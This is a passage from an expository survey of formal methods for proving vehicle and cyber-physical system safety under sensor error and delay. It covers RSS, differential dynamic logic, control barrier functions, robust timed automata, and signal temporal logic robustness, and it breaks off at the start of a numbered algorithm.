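Roohi and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they wrote RSS as formulas about signals. They added a *delay signal* that gives, for every moment and every pair of cars, the time when one car's current information about the other was recorded. That information may be up to ρ seconds old, and so may a car's information about itself. The policy takes all distances and speeds from these observations.

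They argue informally that cars following this policy can crash. The original distance assumes exact, current speeds and lets the cars come arbitrarily close, so the same formula with old values gives too short a distance. They did not know how to repair it, and asked whether a safe distance still exists at all, or only if speeds and accelerations are limited at all times. The 0.1 s example needs a permanent limit on acceleration, so it supports the second possibility, at least for cars in a single lane.

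Safety under delay was the first of five problems they posed. The second is whether the policy is robustly safe, meaning safe for all signals near the observed one. If their argument about delay is right, the answer is no, because every signal counts as near itself and at least one signal contains a crash. The third and fourth are whether cars can follow the policy whatever the delays are, and whether they can still do so after small deviations. The last is whether, in every crash, at least one car broke the rules. With delays, two cars may disagree about when the gap became too short, and the rules assign blame by what each car did after that moment.

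Roohi and colleagues compared ten versions of nine automatic tools, including SpaceEx, Flow* and UPPAAL. None could express these problems, and each lacked at least three of six features.

| Feature | Why the problems need it | Versions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-linear dynamics | The safe distance contains squared speeds | 5 of 10 |
| Ranges of acceleration | The policy limits acceleration but doesn't fix its value | 6 of 10 |
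| Delays | Controllers act on old observations | 10 of 10 |
| Unlimited positions and speeds | The model sets no end to the road | 5 of 10 |
| Unlimited time | The cars must never collide | 4 of 10 |
| Robustness | The question concerns a whole neighbourhood of signals | 10 of 10 |

Delays are needed even when the response time is zero, because the correct action depends on when the gap first became too short.

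Strauss and Mitsch solved part of the wider task five years later. Their proof includes the response time and covers cars driving in the same or opposite directions along a lane. But it assumes that each car has exact, current readings, so it doesn't cover the delayed or robust version of the safety problem. They also leave sideways motion to future work. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logical foundations of the rules, cites the benchmark alongside PURSS, a proposal to make RSS account for perceptual uncertainty.

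### Proofs with separate sensed and true positions

Strauss and Mitsch wrote their proof in *differential dynamic logic*, a language for statements about machines that combine software with physical motion. It describes the machine as a *hybrid program*, in which some steps are decisions by the controller and others are differential equations that run for a while. The step `x := *` gives x an arbitrary value, and the step `?F` lets the program continue only if F is true. A noisy position sensor takes two steps:

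`s := *; ?(|s − p| ≤ Δ)`

The true position is p, the sensed position is s, and the error bound is Δ. In the program, s can take any value within Δ of p. The controller then uses s to make decisions, while the differential equations describe how p changes.

A safety theorem in this logic has the form

start condition → [`(sense; control; move)*`] no collision.

The star allows any number of rounds, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". A proof of such a statement uses a *loop invariant*, a condition that is true at the start, stays true after every round and rules out a collision. For RSS, the invariant is that the rear car, braking gently, would stop no further along the road than the front car, braking hard.

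Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used this method for a robot that only approximately knows its own location. The robot may keep driving if its distance from an obstacle, along at least one of the two axes, is more than

v²/2b + V·v/b + (a/b + 1)·(a·T²/2 + T·(v + V)) + Δ.

The first term is the robot's braking distance from speed v at rate b. The second is how far an obstacle with top speed V can move while the robot brakes. The long product accounts for the time T until the controller's next decision, during which the robot may accelerate at a. The sensing error adds only Δ.

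Separate theorems cover speed errors and weak brakes. If the speed reading may be off, the controller replaces the speed v with the highest speed consistent with the reading. If the brakes may deliver less than the controller asks for, it replaces the braking rate b with the weakest braking it might get. Suppose a robot drives at 10 m/s, brakes at 4 m/s², accelerates at up to 2 m/s² and decides every 0.1 s, and that obstacles move at up to 2 m/s. Without any of these errors, it must keep 19.3 m from obstacles. A location error of 0.5 m adds 0.5 m, a speed error of 0.5 m/s adds 1.6 m, and brakes that deliver only 80% of the requested braking add 4.5 m.

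The theorem prover KeYmaera accepted all three proofs. They hold for any values of the symbols, so a robot that gets a better sensor needs a new value of Δ but no new proof. The proofs have some gaps for use in traffic. Each theorem covers only one imperfection. The location theorem assumes that the robot knows the obstacle's exact position, so for a car detected by sensors, Δ would also have to include the error in the car's position. The speed theorem assumes that the robot knows for certain when it has stopped.

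The guarantee, which Mitsch and colleagues call *passive safety*, is also fairly weak. The robot never collides while it is moving, but something may still run into it after it stops. A car that stops in a motorway lane could satisfy this and still cause a crash. The obstacle may also move in any direction, including straight at the robot. With the motorway numbers from the RSS example and an obstacle that can move at 30 m/s, the formula gives 383 m, compared with 79 m under RSS. The RSS distance is shorter because it assumes that the car ahead keeps moving forwards and brakes no harder than b_max.

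*Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024) extends differential dynamic logic to measure how much a sensor error reduces safety, which a yes-or-no theorem doesn't show. It also uses separate variables for physical and sensed values, and lets an attacker shift the sensed values by a bounded amount. Because the attacker may choose any shift within the bound, the analysis covers ordinary bounded noise too.

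In an introductory example from Xiang and colleagues, a car at 100 km/h has to start braking at least 40 m from an obstacle, and its controller starts at 60 m. An attacker who can shift the distance reading by 10 m delays braking until 50 m, which is still safe but cuts the spare distance from 20 m to 10 m. To measure this loss, they define *forward robustness* as the shortest distance from any reachable state to an unsafe one under attack, divided by the same distance without the attack. A ratio of 1 means the attack has no effect on the margin. *Backward robustness* makes the same comparison using the distance between the permitted starting states and those that could lead to a crash. Xiang and colleagues prove that their method never underestimates the loss of safety, so an engineer can use it to compare designs.

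### A car in a crosswind

These proofs cover controllers that people wrote as explicit rules. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) prove a similar property for a small neural network that steers a car. They prove that the car never leaves a straight road 6 units wide while wind pushes it sideways, provided that the wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step and the position sensor is off by at most 0.25 units. At each step, the network receives the current and previous sensor readings and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity.

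The proof depends on one condition on the network. When both readings lie within 3.25 units of the centre line, its output must satisfy

|output + 2 × current reading − previous reading| < 1.25.

This condition can be derived by hand. If neither the wind nor the car's velocity changed, the car would repeat its last sideways movement and arrive at twice its current position minus its previous one. The controller must cancel this offset using only noisy sensor readings. The error in the current reading counts twice, adding up to 0.5 units, and the error in the previous reading adds up to 0.25. The network's own deviation adds less than 1.25, and the change in the wind adds at most 1. The total is less than 3 units, half the width of the road.

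By the same sum, the network may deviate by up to 2 − 3δ when the sensor error is at most δ, so a less accurate sensor requires a more accurate network. At δ = 0.67, even a perfect controller of this kind would have no margin.

Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda, a theorem prover, that every network that meets the condition keeps the car on the road. A second program, Marabou, checked that their trained network meets it. Their tool, Vehicle, translates a single written specification for both programs, so nobody has to write the condition twice and keep the versions consistent. However, Agda doesn't recheck Marabou's result, and the proof treats the network's arithmetic as exact, while real computers round. Daggitt and colleagues call the example a toy scenario, but it connects a bound on sensor error to a guarantee about the whole closed loop, including a learned controller, for all time.

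### Control barrier functions

A theorem about a fixed controller has to be proved again when the controller changes substantially. Many control engineers instead add a filter that corrects any controller's commands just enough to keep the system safe. Such filters often use a *control barrier function*, a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. For many vehicle models h changes at the rate A(x) + B(x)·u, where u is the command, A(x) is the part that the command can't affect, and B(x) is the command's influence. (Control theorists write these as L_f h and L_g h.) The filter allows only commands for which

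A(x) + B(x)·u ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so h never becomes negative. Among the allowed commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller wanted.

Suppose a rear car's command u sets its speed directly, the leader drives at speed v_L, and the gap g between them must stay above 10 m. With h = g − 10 and α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes u ≤ v_L + 0.5(g − 10). The rear car may approach quickly from far away, but it may drive no faster than the leader once the gap shrinks to 10 m.

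With noisy sensing the filter has only an estimate x̂, and the condition may hold at x̂ but fail at the true state. Dean and colleagues tighten it to

A(x̂) + B(x̂)·u − ε·(L_A + L_α + L_B·|u|) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

Here ε bounds the estimation error, and L_A, L_B and L_α are the most that A(x), B(x) and α(h(x)) can change per unit change in the state. The subtracted term is the most by which the condition could be worse at the true state than at the estimate. So if the tightened condition holds at x̂, the original one holds at the true state. In the car example with a gap error of up to 1 m, A and B don't depend on the gap, and L_α is 0.5. The limit becomes u ≤ v_L + 0.5(ĝ − 11), so the car acts as if the gap were 1 m shorter than estimated.

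The main objection is that there may be no command that meets the tightened condition. If the leader has stopped and the rear car measures a gap of 10.8 m, the condition requires a negative speed, so the rear car would have to reverse even though standing still would be safe. The term with |u| can also make every command useless. If B(x̂) is 0.3 and ε·L_B is 0.4, each extra unit of command improves the left side by at most 0.3, while the |u| term takes away 0.4. The condition can then hold only if it already holds at u = 0.

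Dean and colleagues offer two ways to deal with this. The first, which engineers often use, is to let the filter violate the condition at a high penalty. The filter then always finds a command, but safety is no longer strictly guaranteed. The second is to start from the barrier function and calculate, for each state, the largest error at which a suitable command still exists. This gives the perception team a target, and Dean and colleagues use it to decide where the system needs more training data.

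They tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. With a constant offset of 0.2 in the measured tilt, the vehicle left the safe set under an ordinary filter but stayed inside under the tightened one. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the state. However, this second test doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions. The largest estimation error with the tightened filter was 0.201, slightly above the ε of 0.2, and they estimated the constants L by sampling points on a grid, which can miss the steepest places.

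Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, make the same objection and propose a different condition:

A(x̂) + B(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ γ₁·|B(x̂)| + γ₂·|B(x̂)|²,

with positive constants γ₁ and γ₂. The extra demand disappears where the command has no influence. Everywhere else a strong enough command can meet it. An ordinary barrier function therefore always works here too, provided there is no limit on the command.

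Nanayakkara and colleagues analyse the error in the command, because a wrong estimate affects safety only through the command. Their new condition therefore doesn't contain ε. If the command error is at most γ₁, the original safe set stays safe. If it is larger, the system may leave that set, but only by an amount that they can calculate. In the car example with γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.5, a gap error of 1 m changes the command by 0.5 m/s, and the gap stays at least 10 m. A gap error of 3 m changes the command by 1.5 m/s, and the gap can fall to 9 m but no lower. Because safety degrades gradually, the analysis is still useful when errors exceed the bound, as those of real sensors occasionally do. An engineer still needs ε to know which of the two guarantees applies.

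Even with perfect readings, this protection lets the rear car match the leader's speed only at a distance of 12 m or more, compared with 11 m under Dean and colleagues' condition. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) addresses online adaptation of robust barrier functions.

Nanayakkara and colleagues' answer to the objection only partly applies to cars, because braking is limited and a following car can't reverse away from the leader. With the leader stopped and a reading of 11.5 m, their condition would require a negative speed. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) addresses command limits and estimation error together. Its filter predicts the path the car would follow if a fixed backup controller took over from the estimated state, and requires that path to stay inside the safe set with a margin for the estimation error. The backup controller then supplies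 at least one safe command. RSS uses much the same idea when it reserves enough road for a gentle stop, and the 88.5 m distance extends that reserve to cover every state consistent with the readings.

*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) assumes a known error bound for each component of the state. Each bound can vary with the estimate and with time, so it could grow with distance, as measured errors do.

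## Theorems on small perturbations in cyber-physical systems

The proofs in the previous section needed only a small extra margin to handle a small sensor error. But some systems that are safe with perfect readings become unsafe under any error, however small. Researchers have studied this problem for cyber-physical systems in general, meaning machines in which software controls a physical process. Whether a system tolerates small errors depends largely on whether they fade or add up over time.

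### Errors that accumulate

A *timed automaton* is a finite-state machine with clocks. It is always in one of a finite number of locations, and each transition between locations has a *guard*, a condition on the clock readings. A transition can also reset clocks to zero. Anuj Puri showed in the late 1990s how fragile a safety proof for such a machine can be. De Wulf, Doyen and colleagues, in *Robust Safety of Timed Automata*, work through an example with two clocks, x and y, which can be read in seconds. The machine starts in location A with x = 1 and y = 0, and has three transitions:

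- from A to B while x ≤ 2, resetting x
- from B back to A once y ≥ 2, resetting y
- from B to an error location if x = 0 and y ≥ 2

With perfect clocks, the machine can spend at most 1 s in A, so y is at most 1 when the machine enters B. It then waits at least 1 s for y to reach 2, so x is at least 1 when the machine returns to A, as it was at the start. Whenever x is 0 in B, y is at least 1 s short of the value that leads to the error.

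Now suppose each comparison with a clock can be off by Δ. The machine can leave A when x = 2 + Δ and y = 1 + Δ, then leave B when y = 2 − Δ and x = 1 − 2Δ. The next stay in A can therefore last longer, and each further cycle can take another 2Δ off x. The machine can reach the error on its 50th visit to B, after about 100 seconds, if Δ is 0.01 s, or on its 500th, after about 17 minutes, if Δ is 1 ms. The error is reachable for any positive Δ, however small. Clocks that run slightly too fast or too slow have the same effect.

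If the error transition required y ≥ 3 instead, the machine would be safe for every Δ below a third of a second. The errors would still accumulate, but x cannot fall below zero, so y would never rise far above 2.

De Wulf and colleagues proved that an algorithm can decide, for any timed automaton in which every cycle resets every clock at least once, whether some positive guard error and clock drift leave a given set of bad states unreachable. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that the memory required grows only polynomially with the size of the model, though the running time may grow exponentially. They also repaired gaps in Puri's proof. For example, Puri had claimed that two separate sets of clock values of a certain kind are always at least 1/2 apart, but the correct figure for n clocks is 1/n.

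The theorem covers a control program running on hardware if the automaton is safe for some Δ larger than 3Δ_L + 4Δ_P. Here Δ_L is the most time the program needs for one pass through its loop, and Δ_P is the longest interval between updates of its clock, which is assumed not to drift. With a 10 ms loop and a 1 ms clock, this bound is 34 ms, which the 3-second version of the example tolerates easily.

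De Wulf and colleagues called their own algorithm unusable in practice, and Bouyer, Markey and Sankur still found no efficient one in their later survey, *Robustness in Timed Automata*. But an engineer who already has a value for Δ doesn't need such an algorithm, because widening every guard by that value gives a new timed automaton that an ordinary model checker can check.

Another remedy is to tighten the guards in the design. If a signal must arrive between times l and u, and the timing error is at most δ, the controller aims for the interval from l + δ to u − δ. Bouyer and colleagues give an example of a machine that gets stuck after even the slightest tightening. Likewise, the tightened barrier condition for noisy sensing could leave the car with no permitted command.

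How much Puri's result matters depends on how long the system runs. *The Surprising Robustness of (Closed) Timed Automata against Clock-Drift* considers automata whose guards include their end points. If such an automaton is safe with perfect clocks, then for any fixed number of steps there is some positive drift under which it stays safe. The tolerable error may shrink as the number of steps grows. In the two-second example, an hour of operation is about 1,800 cycles, and Δ must stay below 0.28 ms.

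### Accepting runs only with their neighbours

*Robust timed automata* (Gupta, Henzinger and Jagadeesan, 1997) redefines acceptance so that similar runs are accepted or rejected together. Two runs are close if they contain the same events in the same order and the times of matching events differ little. For example, if three events happen at 1, 2 and 3 s in one run and at 0.9, 2.1 and 3.3 s in another, the distance between the runs is 0.3 s, the largest difference. A *tube* is a set of runs that contains, along with each run, all runs within some positive distance of it.

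A robust timed automaton accepts a tube if the runs that the ordinary automaton accepts are *dense* in it, meaning that every run in the tube has accepted runs arbitrarily close to it. An isolated accepted run is therefore not enough for the robust automaton to accept a tube. A machine that requires a pause of between 1 and 2 s accepts the same tubes whether or not pauses of exactly 1 and 2 s are allowed.

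The tube semantics of Gupta and colleagues is weaker than Roohi and colleagues' definition of robustness, which requires every signal in a neighbourhood to be free of collisions. The tube semantics would ignore a crash that happened only at one exact timing. It also misses the fault in Puri's example, because no run with perfect clocks reaches the error location, so no tube contains such a run and the location still counts as unreachable. A safety proof needs Puri's semantics because it adds the behaviour that inexact timing makes possible, while the tube semantics only removes behaviour that depends on exact timing.

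Gupta and colleagues proved that an algorithm can decide whether a robust timed automaton accepts at least one tube. They also conjectured that every robust automaton has a complement, another robust automaton that accepts exactly the tubes that don't overlap with those of the original. Such complements would have helped in checking a system against a requirement, because the usual method is to look for behaviour that the system shares with the requirement's complement.

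In *Robust Undecidability of Timed and Hybrid Systems* (2000), Henzinger and Raskin refuted the conjecture. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every robust timed automaton, whether it accepts all tubes. For rectangular automata, whose variables may change at any rate within an interval, no algorithm can decide whether a location is robustly reachable. Both problems are also undecidable without tubes. Earlier proofs had encoded each computation of a simple computer as a single run, which the slightest change in timing would spoil. Henzinger and Raskin encoded each computation as a whole tube, so the undecidability doesn't depend on unrealistic precision.

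### When noise makes verification easier

A *hybrid system* combines discrete modes, such as "following" and "braking", with equations for continuous motion. *Analysis of hybrid systems* (Fränzle, 1999) presents a verification method for linear and polynomial hybrid systems that can fail only when safety depends on the complete absence of noise. Fränzle considered those cases of no practical interest because no real machine is free of noise.

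*A Survey on Continuous Time Computations* (2009) states a theorem that safety is decidable for robust systems whose states lie in a closed and bounded region. Here, a system is robust if it is unsafe, or if it remains safe under noise of some positive size ε.

Such results rely on running two searches side by side. One follows the noise-free system step by step and stops if it finds an unsafe state. The other computes everything the system could reach with noise of size ε. It stops if none of those states is unsafe, and otherwise tries again with a smaller ε. Each attempt ends because noise turns every reachable point into a small ball of reachable points, and a bounded region has room for only finitely many such balls without overlap. For a robust system, one of the searches succeeds. Both run forever only if the system is safe without noise but unsafe with any amount of it, like the two-second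 machine.

This is consistent with Henzinger and Raskin's result because the two assume different things about ε. Henzinger and Raskin allow a tube to be narrower around one run than around another, so their encoding can use finer and finer distinctions for longer computations. Fränzle's noise has one size for the whole system, so it eventually blurs all of these distinctions. A robustly safe driving policy differs from an ε-robustly safe one in the same way. A sensor has one error bound for the whole drive, so Fränzle's assumption fits it better.

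Asarin and Bouajjani extended the approach in *Perturbed Turing Machines and Hybrid Systems* to several other models of computation and motion. *Measuring robustness of dynamical systems* (2023) examines how much noise a robust system can tolerate and how this relates to the computational complexity of deciding which states it can reach.

Some systems move in discrete steps, each of which may land up to ε from where it should. Such a system is *polynomially robust* if noise of size 2^(−q(n)) doesn't change which points it can reach, where q is a polynomial and n is the length of the description of the start and target points. Earlier work had shown that polynomial memory is enough to decide reachability for polynomially robust systems if they stay within a closed box and the rule for each step is computable in polynomial time and has locally limited steepness. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness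 of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, proved that for suitable classes of robust systems, the problem is also as hard as any that polynomial memory can solve. Robustness therefore makes the problem solvable, but the worst cases are still likely to take exponential time.

### Answers with a tolerance of δ

Fränzle's theorem gives no answer for a system that is safe only without noise, and it may be hard to know in advance whether a system is of that kind. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, avoid the problem by changing the question. An engineer writes the safety requirement as a logical sentence φ and picks a positive rational number δ. The algorithm always stops with one of two correct answers:

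- "true": φ is true
- "δ-false": φ becomes false if every condition t > 0 in it is replaced by t > δ, and every t ≥ 0 by t ≥ δ

Both answers can be correct at once, in which case the algorithm may return either. The theorem requires every "for all" and "there exists" in φ to range over a bounded interval, and every function in φ to be computable to any desired precision. Such functions include sines, exponentials and the solutions of many differential equations. No algorithm can decide exact truth in general for sentences with sines and multiplication.

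The proof turns the sentence φ into one number, α. "For all" and "and" become a minimum, while "there exists" and "or" become a maximum. If α is positive, φ is true. A computer can't always determine whether α is zero, but it can compute α to within δ/4 and compare the result with δ/2. If the result is at least δ/2, then α is at least δ/4, so φ is true. Otherwise α is below 3δ/4, and the stricter sentence is false.

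For the following car with a 20 m target gap, a constant error e in the estimated gap makes the true gap 20 − e(1 − exp(−0.5t)). Suppose the true gap must stay above 19 m for ten seconds, for every e between −1 and 1 m. Then α is the smallest true gap minus 19 m, which is 0.0067 m. With δ = 0.1 m, the algorithm returns "δ-false" because the gap doesn't always stay above 19.1 m. With δ = 0.005 m, it returns "true".

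In this example, e is the sensor error and δ is only a tolerance of the calculation, so a "δ-false" answer doesn't show that a sensor error of size δ causes a crash. It may reflect a real danger or just a thin margin, and a smaller δ can help tell which. A "true" answer is exact, so the method is sound.

Gao and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete for a sentence with only "there exists" quantifiers and functions such as sine and exponential. With many differential equations, it is PSPACE-complete. Solvers already attempt many problems that are at least as hard.

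*Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) applies the idea to hybrid systems with bounded states. The algorithm reports either that the system cannot reach an unsafe state within k mode changes and a time limit M, or that a version of it perturbed by δ can. Puri's example shows why the limits k and M matter. With a small enough δ, the analysis would show that the two-second machine is safe over 20 cycles, but the same timing error might cause a failure later.

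### Input-to-state stability

Control engineers have their own way of distinguishing systems in which errors fade from those in which they accumulate. Eduardo Sontag introduced *input-to-state stability* in 1989. A system has this property if its deviation x from the desired state always satisfies

|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(largest disturbance up to time t).

The function β grows with the initial deviation and falls to zero over time. The function γ is zero when there is no disturbance and grows with the size of the disturbance. The bound depends on the largest disturbance, not their sum, so small errors can't build up without limit. If a car estimates its position by integrating its speed readings, the estimation error has no such bound, because a constant speed error of 0.01 m/s shifts the estimate by 36 m in an hour.

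The following car satisfies this bound. Its deviation is the difference between the gap and 20 m, and the disturbance is the error in the estimated gap. The term β is the initial deviation times exp(−0.5t), and γ is the largest error. If the car starts at a gap of 30 m with errors of up to 1 m, then after 4 s the initial deviation contributes at most 1.35 m and the sensor error at most 1 m, so the gap is between 17.65 and 22.35 m. Over time, the contribution of the initial deviation decays toward zero, leaving at most 1 m from the sensor error.

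Stability alone doesn't rule out a collision, because it requires only that some functions β and γ exist, and these may allow a deviation larger than the distance to the car in front. In the same example, suppose the controller overestimates the leader's speed by 10 m/s for a long time. This error also counts as a disturbance, and it changes the gap by up to 20 m, so the cars collide even though the system is as stable as before.

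A collision is possible even with perfect sensors. Suppose the controller sets the car's acceleration to 0.04 m/s² for every metre by which the gap to the leader exceeds 20 m, plus 0.08 m/s² for every metre per second by which the leader is faster. The loop is stable, but the car overshoots the 20 m target gap. If it starts 60 m behind the leader, at the leader's constant speed, it speeds up, brakes too late and hits the leader after about 14.5 seconds.

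To prove safety, an engineer has to calculate β and γ and show that their sum is smaller than the available room for every permitted start and disturbance. Because the brakes are limited, a bound that holds for small disturbances may fail for large ones. An engineer can also measure the deviation from the set of safe states instead of from the target, as in Nanayakkara and colleagues' limit on how far the car can leave that set.

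### Small violations of assumptions

Most safety requirements have the form "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds". In ordinary logic, such a statement is true whenever the assumption is false. A controller that guarantees a safe gap for sensor errors below 1 m would therefore meet its specification even if it hit the vehicle ahead after a single error of 1.01 m. In *A science of CPS robustness*, Tabuada proposes that small violations of the assumption should cause only small violations of the guarantee.

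*Robust linear temporal logic* (rLTL), by Tabuada and Neider, builds robustness into the logic. It is based on linear temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of steps, such as "p always holds". rLTL has five truth values instead of two, one for true and four for increasingly serious violations.

| Value | Meaning for "p always holds" | Example, where p is "the sensor error is below 1 m" |
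|---|---|---|
| 1111 | p holds at every step | The sensor always stays within its bound |
| 0111 | p fails, but only finitely often | The error is too large for a few seconds and then never again |
| 0011 | p both holds and fails infinitely often | The error is too large in every tunnel |
| 0001 | p holds at least once, but only finitely often | The sensor breaks for good after an hour |
| 0000 | p never holds | The sensor is misaligned from the start |

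An implication is fully true if the guarantee's truth value is at least as high as the assumption's. Otherwise, it takes the guarantee's value. If the sensor error is too large for only a few seconds, the implication therefore allows the gap to be too short for a limited time, but not forever.

For cars this is too lenient, because a collision can also be over in a few seconds. One fix is to write the guarantee as "the cars have never collided so far". This stays false after a crash, so its value drops to 0001 and the implication is no longer fully true. The values depend on how often a condition fails, not on how many metres it fails by, so distances need another measure, such as the robustness value of signal temporal logic.

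The extra information makes verification slower. In the worst case, the time grows with 5 to the power of the formula's length, compared with 2 to that power for the ordinary logic. Tabuada reports much smaller differences for Evrostos, a tool that handles part of rLTL. On eight requirements for a model of a telephone system, Evrostos took between 1.03 and 3.5 times as long as an ordinary check. Seven of the requirements were false in the ordinary logic. Under rLTL, three of these held infinitely often and four held only finitely often.

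*From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, by Mascle, Neider and colleagues, applies the logic to monitoring systems as they run. Their example is a drone that should always be stable but has a shaky take-off. An ordinary monitor reports a violation and its verdict can't change afterwards, whereas an rLTL monitor can report an improvement once the drone steadies. In an established set of test formulas, 44% could leave an ordinary monitor permanently without a verdict, but all of them were monitorable in rLTL. However, no monitor can determine from a finite recording whether a fault will return infinitely often, so an rLTL monitor can't always distinguish 0111 from 0011.

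In *RobTL*, Castiglioni, Loreti and Tini (2022) measure the size of a violation directly. Their Robustness Temporal Logic compares a system with a disturbed copy of itself, representing each as a sequence of probability distributions over possible states, one for each time step. A formula can require, for example, that for the next 20 seconds a sensor offset never shifts the distribution of gaps by more than half a metre.

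The distance between two distributions is a Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn one into the other. It can be one-sided, so that only changes for the worse count. The checking program, STARK, estimates these distances from simulated runs. It returns "true", "false" or, if the statistical error is too large to decide, "unknown", in which case the user needs more runs or different parameters. Castiglioni and colleagues applied STARK to an engine under attack by adversaries who try to overstress the equipment.

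Like Yan and colleagues' bound on the average deviation, this distance can be small even when a rare deviation is large. If a sensor fault shortened the gap by 20 m in one run out of 1,000 and changed nothing in the others, the distance between the two distributions would be 2 cm, well within a limit of half a metre.

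## From one simulated run to all runs near it

A simulation covers one run, with one starting state and one history of sensor errors. An engineer can draw conclusions about other possible runs by calculating how far the simulated run is from breaking the requirement and how far the others can stray from it. If the first distance is larger, all of those runs meet the requirement too.

### A requirement as a number

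*Signal temporal logic* (STL) is a formal language for requirements on signals. Its formulas start from comparisons such as g ≥ 5, where g is the gap in metres. They combine these with "and", "or" and "not", and with "always" and "eventually" over a stated interval of time. A following car might have these two requirements:

- Always, for the next 10 s: g ≥ 5.
- Always: if g < 10, then eventually, within 4 s: g ≥ 15.

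The second one lets the gap shorten briefly, for example when another car cuts in, as long as the autonomous car soon restores a longer gap.

A signal either satisfies a formula or it doesn't. The formula also has a *robustness value* for that signal, which a program can calculate by starting with the innermost subformulas and working outwards.

| Part of the formula | Value |
|---|---|
| g ≥ c | g − c |
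| not A | The value of A with its sign changed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two values |
| A or B | The larger of the two values |
| always A | The smallest value of A in the interval |
| eventually A | The largest value of A in the interval |

Suppose the gap never falls below 7.2 m. The first requirement then has a value of 7.2 − 5 = 2.2 m.

The second takes more steps. "If A, then B" means "not A, or B", so its value is the larger of those two. Suppose the gap, measured every second from 0 s, is 12, 9, 8, 11 and 16 m, then stays at 17 m. At 1 s the gap is 1 m too short for "not g < 10", so that part has a value of −1 m. The gap reaches 17 m within the next 4 s, so the "eventually" part has a value of 2 m, which is the larger of the two. No other moment has a lower value, so the whole formula has a value of 2 m.

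*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) proves that if a formula has a positive value r for some signal, then every signal that always stays closer than r to it also satisfies the formula. If the value is negative, every signal that always stays closer than its absolute value violates the formula. A value of zero doesn't determine whether the formula is satisfied. The paper uses metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL.

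In the first example, the verdict holds for every gap signal within 2.2 m of the simulated one. If each car's position may be off by up to 1 m, the gap may be off by up to 2 m, so the verdict still holds. With position errors of up to 1.2 m, it would not hold, because the true gap could be 4.8 m.

A comparison's value can differ from the size of the sensor error it tolerates. For a two-second rule, g − 2v ≥ 0, a speed error of 1 m/s changes the left side by 2 m, so a value of 2.2 tolerates a speed error of only 1.1 m/s. Fainekos and Pappas avoid this problem by defining the value as the distance from the current state to the nearest state where the comparison switches between true and false.

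A simulation also produces only samples, and the gap may dip between them. Fainekos and Pappas therefore require a limit on how much the signal can change between samples. At ten samples a second, every moment is within 0.05 s of a sample. If the cars can approach each other at up to 10 m/s, the gap may dip 0.5 m below the nearest sample, which leaves 1.7 m of the 2.2 m margin. That is too little to cover a 2 m error in the gap. Taking 50 samples a second would leave 2.1 m, which is enough.

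The calculated value can be smaller than the true margin. Suppose a car must always be in view of at least one of two roadside cameras. One covers the road from 1 m left of the lane's centre to 2 m right of it, and the other from 2 m left to 1 m right. A car on the centre line is 1 m inside each area, so the formula's value is 1 m. But the car would have to move 2 m to be out of view of both cameras. Fainekos and Pappas give this example in abstract form, along with a more extreme one in which a formula that every signal satisfies has a value of zero.

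These errors understate the margin, and they come from "or", "eventually" and similar operators. When a signal satisfies a formula built only from comparisons, "and" and "always", the value is exact, so the 2.2 m in the first example is the true margin.

Other programs use the value to hunt for failures, by changing a simulation until the value becomes negative.

### When the error changes the run

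The theorem compares signals regardless of what produced them, so it can be applied directly to the log of a completed drive. If the sensed gap never fell below 7.2 m and was never off by more than 2 m, the true gap was always at least 5.2 m, whatever the controller did. Predicting a future drive from a simulation with perfect sensors requires more than this theorem, because a wrong reading changes the command, and the car then follows a different trajectory.

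The acceleration controller from the stability example, which overshot its 20 m target gap, illustrates the difference. Suppose the car starts 20 m behind a leader, at the same speed, and the leader holds that speed. With perfect readings, the gap stays at 20 m. If the requirement is a gap of at least 17 m, the run's value is 3 m, so a 1 m error in the estimated gap seems harmless.

But this loop tends to oscillate, and an error that switches between +1 and −1 m about every 16 s, in time with the oscillation, makes the oscillation grow. After 80 s the true gap can be 3.1 m too short, which breaks the requirement. Over a longer time the worst case approaches 3.2 m. With the controller in the first worked case, which sets the car's speed directly, a 1 m error never makes the gap wrong by more than 1 m.

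Decisions can amplify errors much more. If a car overtakes whenever it measures at least 200 m of free road, a 1 cm error can determine whether it pulls out.

According to Fainekos and Pappas, if every run of the system stays within δ of the simulated run, and the robustness value is greater than δ, then every run satisfies the formula. δ is 1 m for the first controller above and 3.2 m for the second. For a more complicated system, someone has to find δ.

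In *Systematic Simulation using Sensitivity Analysis*, Donzé and Maler use the derivative of the state at time t with respect to the starting state. A program can compute this *sensitivity* while it simulates the run. For the speed controller it is exp(−0.5t), so starting 1 m further back makes a difference of only 14 cm after 4 s. Donzé and Maler use sensitivities to work out how much of the starting set a finite number of simulations covers, which in most cases lets them verify that the system avoids the bad states. For non-linear systems, though, a derivative describes only runs that are extremely close together, and a strict proof needs a bound that holds across the whole neighbourhood.

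### Building a tube

Duggirala, Mitra and Viswanathan (2013), in *Verification of Annotated Models from Executions*, call such a bound a *discrepancy function* β and ask the user to supply one for each mode of the system, such as cruising or braking. The distance at time t between the runs from any two starting states x and x′ is at most β(x, x′, t), which shrinks to zero as x′ approaches x.

Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017), in *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, describe the algorithm that uses it:

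1. Cover the set of starting states with small balls, and simulate one run from the centre of each.
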